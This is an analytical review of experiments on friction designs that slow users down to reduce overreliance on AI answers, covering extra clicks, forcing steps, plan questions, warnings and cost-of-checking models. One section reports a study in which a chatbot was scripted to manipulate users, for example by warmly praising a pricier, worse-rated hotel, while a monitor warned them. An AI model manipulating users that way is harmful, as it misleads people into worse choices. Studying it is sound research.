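The wedding question comes from an experiment in which Collins and colleagues gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Of these, 47 could see the AI's answer with one click. The other 53 sometimes had to click a second button, beside a message comparing their skill with the AI's. One example message gave the AI's average score in mathematics as 3 out of 10 and the participant's estimated score as 4.

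To decide who should see this friction, Collins and colleagues gave everyone a short quiz with five questions on each topic. If *t* is the topic of a question, the rule was

friction = 1 if the user's quiz score on *t* is higher than the AI's accuracy on *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The formula printed in their paper has the comparison the other way round, but the number of people who met the friction fits only this version:

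| | AI's accuracy | Participants who met friction |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | about 30% | 42 of 53 |
| Mathematics | about 30% | 49 of 53 |
| Computer science | about 60% | 12 of 53 |
| Biology | about 90% | 0 of 53 |

The AI was an OpenAI model from 2022, and the researchers deliberately made it less accurate on foreign policy and computer science. Current models would get nearly all of these questions right, so the same rule would hardly ever apply now.

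The friction group asked to see the AI's answer significantly less often on every topic. But how often people ask for an answer doesn't measure overreliance, because a person can look at a wrong answer and reject it. Collins and colleagues recorded only final answers, so they couldn't tell whether a participant had needed the AI or benefited from it. Some participants wrote that they had clicked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had.

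If the friction had mainly stopped people from accepting wrong answers, their accuracy should have risen on the topics where the AI was weak. It rose from 40% to 46% in foreign policy, a difference about as large as its standard error, and fell from 67% to 66% in mathematics. Even without friction, people scored far above the AI's 30% in mathematics, so they can't have been accepting its wrong answers very often, and there may have been little overreliance for a second click to reduce.

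The friction group also took four or five seconds longer per question on those two topics, but the differences weren't significant. The click itself takes only a moment, so some people may have spent the extra time working on the problem instead of asking the AI, but the experiment doesn't show this.

The most surprising result was in biology, where requests fell even though the friction group never saw the second button on that topic. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who had read about the AI's poor record on other subjects expected it to be poor at biology too, or that the messages had made them more confident in themselves. At the end, participants guessed how many questions out of 100 the AI would answer correctly, and the friction group's average guesses were lower on all four topics. Its guess for foreign policy was 45 instead of 53, which was closer to the truth, but its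 guess for biology was 55 instead of 60, when the AI was right about 90% of the time. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest how friction aimed at overreliance on one subject could cause underreliance on another.

The message may also have misled people about themselves. A participant with two right answers out of five had an estimated skill of 40%, enough to trigger the friction when the AI's accuracy was 30%. Someone guessing at random among four options would get at least two out of five right with a probability of

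1 − 0.75⁵ − 5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of people who knew nothing about a topic would have read that they were better at it than the AI. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that five questions give only a rough estimate.

Like Facebook's pop-up about COVID-19 links, this friction combined an obstacle with information, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Some participants credited the information. One wrote that the message was "a major factor" because it gave data on how the two compared. A group that saw the second button without the message would have shown the effect of the click alone.

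Research on computer security also suggests that an obstacle works better when it directs attention. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) on "attractors", features of a security warning that temporarily block a risky action. Participants who encountered attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

### An incomplete explanation

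Another way to make people think is to show them only part of an AI's explanation, so that they have to work out the rest and might notice a mistake as they do. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments with 264 and 210 participants, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*.

Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it more. Buçinca and colleagues had found the opposite. In their study, people followed wrong advice that came with an explanation, and a forcing step helped them resist it.

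The difference may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, "23 × 8 = 190" is a complete explanation of a wrong answer, and the user can find the mistake by doing one multiplication. If the AI shows only "23 × 8", the error is harder to see because the user has to work out the product and remember to compare it with the number of guests.

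### Questions about an AI's plan

A required question can direct attention to a particular part of the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each task, everyone saw the same plan of four or six steps and the same draft based on it. The researchers had prepared both with GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained an error. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

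Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was to use. What happened next depended on their group:

| Group | Participants | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

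Participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. Ghosh and colleagues compared this feedback with the errors they had planted, and counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between these two groups was significant (χ² = 10.25, adjusted *p* = .008). Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.19. With two groups of similar size, that corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The group that answered both kinds of question did not differ significantly from any other.

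Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but its advantage over the control group, which clicked "Proceed", wasn't significant. The result shows that one question worked better than another, which is weaker evidence for required questions than a clear improvement over the control group would have been. The test may also overstate how certain the difference is. The reported V implies 285 separate judgments, or three faulty plans for each of 95 people, but three judgments by the same person are likely to resemble each other and so carry less information than three by different people.

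A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. The adjusted accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, which reverses the order in the raw data. The most likely explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgments, because it also gives higher figures for the tasks with errors, on which participants actually did worse. If the figures are error rates, the adjusted accuracies become 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, and the order matches the raw data. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the second analysis can't show whether the assumptions question led to higher accuracy than the control.

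Questions about assumptions may work better than questions about hypothetical failures. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant hadn't known how to start checking a draft. A question about the assumptions behind a step led this participant to notice that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material. Imagining that a step failed leads less directly to that kind of discovery. It may even make the step seem more important, without prompting people to ask whether it belongs in the plan. Both questions sent people back to the plan and the source material, including people who had skipped the plan at first.

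The assumptions question also gave people more help than the what-if questions, which used a standard template. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for every step in advance, and participants could choose from them or add their own. These suggestions may have alerted people to problems they wouldn't have thought of, so the advantage could come from the content of the options as much as from the kind of reasoning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another case in which a specific question helped. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged an argument's logic better when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it explained its assessment or gave none.

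### A required reply to a warning

In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with a manipulative chatbot, a plain warning made people less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations, but requiring them to write a reply as well had no detectable further benefit.

Each participant received 28 messages from the chatbot, ten of which contained a scripted manipulation. The monitoring program showed a prompt that named the suspected tactic and told the participant to reconsider the message. Both warning groups got the same kind of prompt, but one group could dismiss it and continue, while the other had to type a reply first. They could type anything, at any length, so the requirement made them pause and type but didn't ensure that they checked the recommendation.

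When participants chose between two real hotels, the chatbot warmly praised the one that cost more and had lower Google ratings. Participants could use links to look up both hotels. They had to look at the prices and ratings to discover the problem, but they could write a reply without doing so. In the control group, 50% chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received the plain warning.

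The program also interrupted people often. Its average error rates imply that each person in the reply group got about 13 warnings, nearly one for every two messages, and that about four of those were on messages with no scripted manipulation. Someone who has just had to justify accepting an innocent message about a restaurant may put less thought into the next reply. People who could dismiss the warning spent much less effort on each false alarm.

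Poonsiriwong and colleagues offer a different explanation based on dual-process theory. They suggest that a brief warning may trigger a quick, cautious reaction, while composing a reply may use up attention that people need to examine the message. To support the idea that attention matters, they cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings less often when the warnings appeared at moments that interfered less with their main task. They describe their explanation as a hypothesis because they didn't measure attention or mental effort. They also suggest that people who have to write about a recommendation may talk themselves into it.

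With 30 people in each group, the differences between groups may be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for compliance in the reply group runs from 1 point below the plain-warning group to 19 points above it. Compared with the control group, the reply group could have been from no better to 18 points better.

The warning seems to have worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups didn't differ significantly. The experiment measured compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so it estimates the gain in the break-even rule but not any loss from the warning making people reject good suggestions too.

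### When added time goes into checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding about effort suggests a way to predict which kinds of friction will help. Suppose that checking an AI's answer takes *c* seconds, and that people check only if it costs them little enough extra time. If friction makes them wait *w* seconds with everything they need in front of them, they can start checking during the wait. The further time they need is then

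c − w if the wait is shorter than the check, and 0 if it isn't.

A pause of this kind makes checking cheaper, because the person has to spend the time anyway. A task that fills the same time with something else doesn't. For a check that takes 20 seconds:

| Friction or aid | Time it adds | Further time needed to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 20 seconds |
| A second click | 1 second | 20 seconds |
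| A pause with the answer and the evidence in view | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| A written reply that doesn't require checking | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| A warning that halves the search for the error | 0 seconds | 10 seconds |

Most of the results fit this model. In *Adjust for Trust*, the pause came after the advice, which gave people time to examine it. The chatbot users in the experiment by Tan and colleagues had no reply to examine while they waited. The second click used by Collins and colleagues discouraged people from asking for an answer but did not make the answers easier to check. Answering a question about the assumptions behind a plan can be part of checking it. A complete explanation or an accurate warning can shorten the check without adding friction.

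The 2021 meal experiment fits less well. Its on-demand button took only a moment to press, yet it didn't perform significantly worse than the 30-second wait. But anyone who never pressed the button avoided wrong advice without having to check anything.

The model also assumes that people can check the answer. For a prediction about whether a psychiatric patient will become violent, *c* may be longer than any pause a designer could impose, in which case waiting wouldn't help the user. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by comparing waits of equal length in which some people could see the evidence and others couldn't.

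## Why people dislike the friction, and how much that counts

Friction can't improve people's decisions if they switch it off or stop using the tool, and Premise 5 assumes that users will put up with it. Writers who doubt this often cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants in the experiment disliked the forcing designs, but the published ratings show a weaker reaction.

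### The 2021 ratings

After each block of questions, participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

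Complexity was the only rating on which the forcing designs differed significantly from the explanation designs. People were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs, by 0.16 points, though judging by the standard errors the true gap could be anything from about zero to 0.4. They clearly preferred forcing to working without an AI, and found the task no harder with forcing than with an explanation. The complexity rating is hard to interpret, because participants rated the condition without AI the most complex even though it had the simplest screen. They may have been rating the task as much as the interface.

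Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off, based mainly on correlations, between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing may have made them more careful and less happy, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less, so a low rating may reflect their opinion of the AI rather than the obstacle. Some people may also have been better at the task and harder to please. That would explain why people who liked a design more were also worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right, which a simple trade-off wouldn't predict.

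### Who benefited and who minded

Buçinca and colleagues divided participants at the median of a four-question test of Need for Cognition and compared the designs within each half:

| | High scorers, explanation | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
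| Removed the AI's wrong choice | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

Surprisingly, high scorers, who say they enjoy effortful thinking, liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the explanation designs and found them more complex. Low scorers showed no significant dislike.

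High scorers also gained the most from forcing, which worried Buçinca and colleagues because this group was already better at the task. With an AI's help, high scorers found the right ingredient 67% of the time and low scorers 44%, so a design that mainly helps high scorers widens the gap.

But the evidence that the benefit was unequal is weak. On the choice of what to remove, high scorers gained 21 points and low scorers 17, and overreliance fell by about a quarter in both groups. The gap was larger on the full decision, where high scorers gained nine points and low scorers three. The researchers tested each group separately, and by a rough calculation the difference between those two gains is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The difference in how much the two groups disliked forcing could also be due to chance.

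### Six obstacles in a chatbot

Chen and Gero measured the costs of friction in more detail. They gave 24 people eight short writing tasks, such as 50 to 80 words on the pros and cons of universal basic income. Each person wrote one piece with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six friction designs, in an order that varied from person to person. The designs came from the three groups into which Chen and Gero had sorted earlier work:

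| Kind of friction | Design | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a contribution | Long prompt | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long as the prompt |
| Asks for a contribution | Answer first | Draft a response before the chatbot gave its own |
| Restricts access | Held keys | Hold down four keys at once to see the reply |
| Restricts access | Timed view | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time |
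| Reshapes the output | One sentence | Work with replies of a single sentence |
| Reshapes the output | Questions only | Work with a chatbot that replied only with questions |

After each task, participants rated their workload, including their frustration, and how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. Later they did 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down as much of each piece as they could remember. Two researchers scored this recall from 0% to 100%. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the average changes were:

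| | Workload | Frustration | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | +5.7 | +7.6 | +1.9 | +23 points |
| Answer first | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +7 points |
| Held keys | +4.6 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +23 points |
| Timed view | +5.7 | +7.5 | +1.2 | +29 points |
| One sentence | +4.6 | +5.8 | +1.4 | +21 points |
| Questions only | +5.6 | +6.5 | +2.3 | +40 points |
| Writing without AI | +3.4 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +50 points |

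All six designs significantly increased workload and ownership. All but "answer first" significantly improved recall, which averaged 38% with the ordinary chatbot. In a last test, participants tried to identify which of four sentences they had written. They succeeded 63% of the time for pieces written with the ordinary chatbot. Only "one sentence" (100%) and "questions only" (96%) raised that figure significantly. With both, participants had to put most of the text together themselves.

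A piece also took longer, on average, with every friction design (5.2 to 6.6 minutes) than without AI (about 4.5 minutes) or with the ordinary chatbot (about 3.2 minutes). Writing without AI also produced the strongest sense of ownership, the best recall and the least added frustration. Someone who cared only about those things would do better to write without the chatbot. Friction is worth the trouble only if the chatbot adds something else, such as better ideas or fewer mistakes, and the experiment didn't measure either.

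Frustration was a poor sign of benefit. Participants remembered less and felt less ownership with the two most frustrating designs, "long prompt" and "timed view", than with "questions only". They were often annoyed when the effort had nothing to do with the writing. With "timed view", one person lost access to a reply before finishing reading it. But "questions only" could annoy people too. One participant had already settled on an argument and wanted evidence for it, so more questions didn't help.

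Some participants found ways around the obstacles. One reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another by pasting the chatbot's earlier text back into new prompts. They met the rule without any more thought, much as many Twitter users added a single word when the company asked for a comment. Other people adapted more usefully. With "one sentence", they sent an average of six prompts per piece instead of two, and some built an argument by asking for a thesis, then a claim, then evidence.

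The "answer first" design, which is a commit-first design, added the least workload and frustration. In interviews, people named it second most often as the design that gave them the greatest sense of ownership. But this popular form of friction didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this is because people who had contributed an idea could still adopt the chatbot's finished text without reading it closely.

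### Questions that felt helpful

People may be able to judge how annoying a design is but not how much it helps them. Ghosh and colleagues asked participants to rate the required questions they had answered about an AI's plan. Those who answered both the assumptions question and the what-if questions rated the questions significantly more helpful than did those who answered only one kind. But answering both had no significant advantage in reducing overreliance. The group that answered only the assumptions question overrelied least and also reported the least mental effort from the questions.

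Ghosh and colleagues state in their summary that users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions question. That difference wasn't significant, so the mismatch between perceived helpfulness and actual effect is clearest for the group that answered both. People may have taken a longer exercise as a sign of a more thorough check, just as participants in Tan and colleagues' study took a slow reply as a sign of a more thoughtful AI.

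The same study gives some reason for optimism about premise 5. Overall workload did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the control group. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds of question and the version with none. Six preferred the assumptions question, four the what-if questions, and one no question. Ten of the 12 said they would want at least one kind of question in everyday AI tools. But they gave these answers to a researcher after a single session, and might feel differently about a question that appeared with every draft.

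### The same obstacle, opposite reactions

Averages can hide strong disagreement. In *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), six designers used an AI tool to come up with ideas for student products. The tool first showed its ideas normally. In later tasks, it hid every second word, displayed the words slowly one at a time, or replaced the idea with a cryptic metaphor.

One designer enjoyed the metaphors because they left the direction open, and another treated them as a small game. A third already skimmed AI text for keywords, so the missing words were hardly an obstacle. A fourth, who had copied the AI's text word for word when there was no friction, found all of it "just annoying" and wanted ideas quickly to move on. Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it.

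The 2021 ratings suggest the opposite, since people who scored low on Need for Cognition didn't mind forcing. But the two studies measured different traits. Kocaballi and colleagues judged from interviews how well each designer tolerated ambiguity, a trait that matters more when the AI's output is a riddle than when it is a meal suggestion. Their study had six participants, so it can show that reactions vary but not which trait predicts them. All six also tried the designs in the same order, so the designer who gave up on the metaphors may have been tired by then.

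### What dislike is evidence of

The practical worry is that friction will drive people away. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva argues in Communications of the ACM that users of consumer applications typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. He thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to accept that effort. This is an expert's opinion, and the article gives no data on how many people leave.

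*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) offers some indirect support from 250,000 conversations. The researchers used an AI model to find moments of friction, defined as anything that slowed a user down, including vague prompts and AI errors. Friction was most often productive in high-stakes tasks that weren't routine. Productive friction could, for example, lead to a clearer request, while unproductive friction could frustrate users or make them abandon the conversation. Because little of this friction was deliberate, the study can't show how people would react to a designed pause.

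Laboratory experiments can't measure abandonment well either, because researchers pay people to finish. They can show whether people faced with friction use the AI less during the session, and in one large experiment those people used it more. In *Who Thinks First?*, 398 people wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. Some had an ordinary chatbot. Others began with a chatbot that guided them but didn't write for them until their essay contained a position and a supporting claim. The second group reported more effort and spent longer writing, but still sent more prompts. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors without AI help. The second group finished this faster, and total time didn't differ significantly between the groups.

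How much people dislike friction may also be a poor guide to how much it helps them. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues on active learning, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. The students preferred passive teaching, which was easier, and believed they had learned more from it, but they had learned more from active learning. Satisfaction with a frictionless AI could mislead users in the same way. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that after people had used an AI that gave complete answers on demand, they did worse on their own and gave up more easily. Ratings collected while the AI was still helping would not reflect these effects.

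The comparison with learning is limited because a student benefits from most of the effort that active learning requires, while someone checking an AI's answers benefits only when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and makes the user wait 30 seconds for each answer, or 50 minutes over 100 answers. If the wait raises accuracy on wrong advice by 19 points, as forcing did in 2021, the user corrects about one more of the AI's five mistakes, before counting any right answers the user now rejects. When little is at stake, refusing to wait that long is probably sensible.

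### Friction only where an error is likely

Buçinca and colleagues suggested using forcing only where the AI is likely to be wrong, which would also save users time. In the earlier example, the AI is right 95% of the time overall but 60% of the time on the tenth of answers it is least certain about, so that tenth contains four of every five mistakes. Applying a 30-second wait only to those answers would cut the total wait per 100 answers from 50 minutes to five and keep about four fifths of the benefit.

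It is hard to know when an error is likely. One approach is to look for moments when the user trusts the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. But the system could time its pauses for those moments only because participants rated their trust after every question, just after learning whether the AI had been right. The researchers couldn't reliably estimate trust from behaviour alone. An everyday tool would have to keep asking users how much they trusted it, which would add more friction.

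Another approach relies on the AI's uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes "selective friction", in which a yellow flag appears beside a prediction when its entropy falls within a chosen range. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question to which the model gives "yes" a probability of *p*,

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

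H is 1 when the model is split evenly between two options, about 0.47 when it gives one of them a 90% probability, and about 0.29 at 95%. A designer might show the flag whenever H is above 0.5. The proposal assumes the model's probabilities are accurate and users have learned what the flag means. Since users can ignore the flag, it is closer to a warning than to friction in the strict sense, but a designer could use the same rule to trigger a pause.

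*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some evidence that uncertainty can identify the right cases. Its researchers used the gap between a model's two highest probabilities to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or keep the person's, and this rule was more accurate than any kind of support they had tested. They applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs testing with new people, and they note that uncertainty doesn't reveal confident mistakes.

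Even knowing exactly when the AI is wrong might not be enough. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, the AI withheld exactly the predictions that were wrong and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. This reduced the harm from following wrong advice, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean that. Withholding advice is a block rather than friction, but a pause that appears only on some answers could cause a similar problem if users assumed that answers without one were safe.

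### Friction fitted to the person

Because people react so differently, a tool might give each user a different amount of friction. Buçinca and colleagues suggested stricter designs for people low in Need for Cognition, who seemed to tolerate them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program that learns from earlier sessions which kind of AI support to show next, given the user's Need for Cognition and competence and the AI's uncertainty. Its designers can set it to aim for accurate decisions or for helping the user learn. The researchers expected people with different levels of Need for Cognition to need different support to learn.

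However, a tool may do better to track how a person uses the AI than to rely on a personality test. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people who overrelied on the AI early in an experiment kept doing so, but that overreliance was only marginally correlated with Need for Cognition and other personality traits. Communications of the ACM describes a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that asks probe questions to estimate how much a user will rely on the AI, and intervenes more when that estimate is high.

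Friction can also respond to what the user has just done. The chatbot in *Who Thinks First?* began writing for people as soon as they had made a start themselves, so fast thinkers didn't have to wait for a timer. To test whether this mattered, the researchers gave another group the full chatbot after the same delays, regardless of what they had written. People who unlocked it through their own progress sent more prompts and later checked AI-written passages faster, and they spotted errors about as accurately as the other group. This is the best evidence so far for fitting friction to the user, but the researchers recruited the comparison group later instead of assigning people at random, so differences between the people could explain part of the result.

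### Friction that users switch on

The simplest way to avoid imposing friction is to let people choose it. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that leads users through a problem with questions and hints instead of just giving the answer. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted this kind of control. One thought a chatbot that asks questions would be useful for studying but should be optional for writing.

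Such modes were released before there was good evidence that they work. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (October 2025) noted that nobody had yet evaluated them systematically in live classrooms. *HelpCoach* (2026) reports on a related tool that helps students get past a difficulty without giving them the full solution. Students welcomed it, and several said it would help them use AI without being "spoonfed" answers. But their ratings of how well they managed their own learning improved no more than those of students with a baseline tool. Their approval of the friction therefore doesn't prove that it helped them, just as dislike wouldn't have proved that it harmed them.

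Optional friction also misses the people who need it if most of those who turn it on would have thought carefully anyway. The people who installed one sec already wanted to use their phones less. A designer who pastes the AI's text straight into a project has little reason to turn on a mode that makes this harder. A tool could instead turn friction on by default and let users turn it off. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend an opt-out because people tend to abandon tools that force friction on them, but they accept that an easy opt-out may defeat the purpose.

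## Where accepting an AI answer differs from sharing a post

Obstacles annoy people both on social media and in AI tools, and some users in both places find ways around them. But accepting an AI answer differs from sharing a post in several ways, and a few of these differences could make an obstacle that helps on social media harmful in an AI tool.

### Doing nothing

A user who decides not to share a post has nothing left to decide, but a doctor who rejects an AI's diagnosis still has to diagnose the patient. If the AI is the better diagnostician, the patient will usually be worse off.

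Suppose the users of a social network are about to share 100 posts, 20 of them false, and friction makes them abandon half at random. They now share 50 posts, 10 of them false. The proportion of false posts is still 20%, so the friction has failed by the standard of premise 1, but fewer people see false posts.

Now suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. Friction makes the person ignore half the AI's advice at random. The person's accuracy is then

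0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

compared with 90% for someone who accepts everything. Random friction halved the number of false posts, but it raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 in 100 to 25.

Someone defending the comparison would object that people don't ignore advice at random. If they stop to think, they should reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Let *w* be the share of wrong advice that friction makes the person ignore, and *r* the share of right advice. If the person's unaided accuracy is 60% in both cases, overall accuracy changes by

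0.1 × 0.6 × w − 0.9 × 0.4 × r = 0.06w − 0.36r

The first term covers the AI mistakes the person corrects, and the second covers the right answers the person replaces with wrong ones. Friction helps only if *w* is more than six times *r*. In the 2021 meal experiment, forcing made people ignore about 16 points more of the wrong advice and about 5 points more of the right advice, a ratio of roughly three to one. That ratio was about enough to break even with an AI that was right 75% of the time, but it would be far too low here. People and AI systems also often find the same cases hard, which raises the required ratio.

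In some professional work, the gap is even wider than in this example. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presents results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through medical cases by asking for information and ordering tests. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks* describes a similar result from a comparison that included real emergency room data.

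By the same reasoning, a physician using references would have to ignore MAI-DxO's wrong diagnoses nearly nine times as readily as its right ones to gain anything on the complex cases. However, the cases were simulated, and the physicians worked alone, without specialist colleagues or the system's advice. The scores indicate how much a physician could lose by ignoring such a system, but not how physicians would use it.

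In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 law students to review debt collection cases in which the creditor wanted to win by default because the debtor hadn't responded. The students had to decide whether each case met seven legal requirements, using a file of about 55 pages. Some students, chosen at random, received an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that gave a verdict on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it.

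Students with the assistant took 26% less time and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average. Across the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. Students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its right advice than they lost from its wrong advice. An obstacle that made them ignore right and wrong recommendations equally often would have prevented more correct answers than mistakes.

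The option of doing nothing also separates the two cases less than these examples suggest. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can often order another test, and a shopper who doubts a chatbot's recommendation can put off the purchase. On social media, not sharing a post has a downside that researchers rarely measure. In the first example, friction also stopped 40 true posts, one of which might have been a flood warning. The difference is therefore partly one of degree, because rejecting a correct AI answer usually loses more than not sharing a post.

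### Knowing a wrong answer when you see it

A reminder about accuracy can help people who would recognise a false headline but aren't thinking about whether it is true. But people often consult an AI because they don't know the answer. A traveller who asks a chatbot to translate a sign may be no better able to judge the translation after looking at it for 30 seconds.

Even people who can judge an answer may not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is often a strategic choice. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, without necessarily being aware of it, and accept the AI's answer if checking isn't worth the trouble. One way to write this is that a person checks when

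(1 − a) × d × B > c

where *a* is how often the person thinks the AI is right, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal and correct a mistake, *B* is the value of a right answer over a wrong one, and *c* is the extra effort of checking, expressed in the same units as *B*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI explained its answer by highlighting its path through the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

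In the first study, the researchers varied the size of the maze. People who saw only the AI's answer overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in either, but in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Solving a maze that size unaided takes much more effort than following a highlighted line.

The next two studies changed how hard the explanation was to use. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people overrelied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. These studies reused participants from the first, so the three aren't independent tests.

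In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they overrelied less when the bonus was higher. In the formula, if checking always reveals a mistake, checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze with the higher bonus and 0.2 cents with the lower one. The last study measured how many of 100 credits in pay people would give up to see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

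The other view is that people accept AI answers out of habit or on a general impression of the AI's competence, without weighing anything. It underlies premise 3. The two accounts make different predictions:

| | Acceptance is a habit | Acceptance is a choice about effort |
|---|---|---|
| A short, empty obstacle, such as an extra click | Breaks the habit, so people check more | Has little effect, because checking is as much work as before |
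| A bigger reward for being right | Has little effect | Makes people check more |
| Evidence that makes mistakes obvious | Helps only if something makes people look | Helps without any friction |
| A long run of right answers | Strengthens the habit | Makes checking seem less worthwhile |

The effect of the bonus is hard to explain if people accept answers purely out of habit. But the choice account can be made to fit many results after the fact, because a researcher can always suppose that checking felt harder or less worthwhile than it looked. Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, explain the meal experiment in two ways. They suggest in one place that forcing made the task harder, and in another that it made relying on the AI take more effort. The second suggestion fits their theory better, because in their maze experiments people who saw only the AI's answer overrelied more when the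 task was harder.

This account also fits a commit-first design, in which the person has already done the work that accepting the answer would have saved. It fits a plain wait less well, because even people who check have to sit through it. It implies that a good obstacle is one people can shorten or avoid by checking.

The formula also poses a problem for any friction that relies on people's willingness to check, because checking becomes less worthwhile as an AI improves and *a* rises. With a 50-cent reward and an AI that is right 99% of the time, a perfect check is worth half a cent. Someone who skips it is acting sensibly but will still accept every mistake the AI makes.

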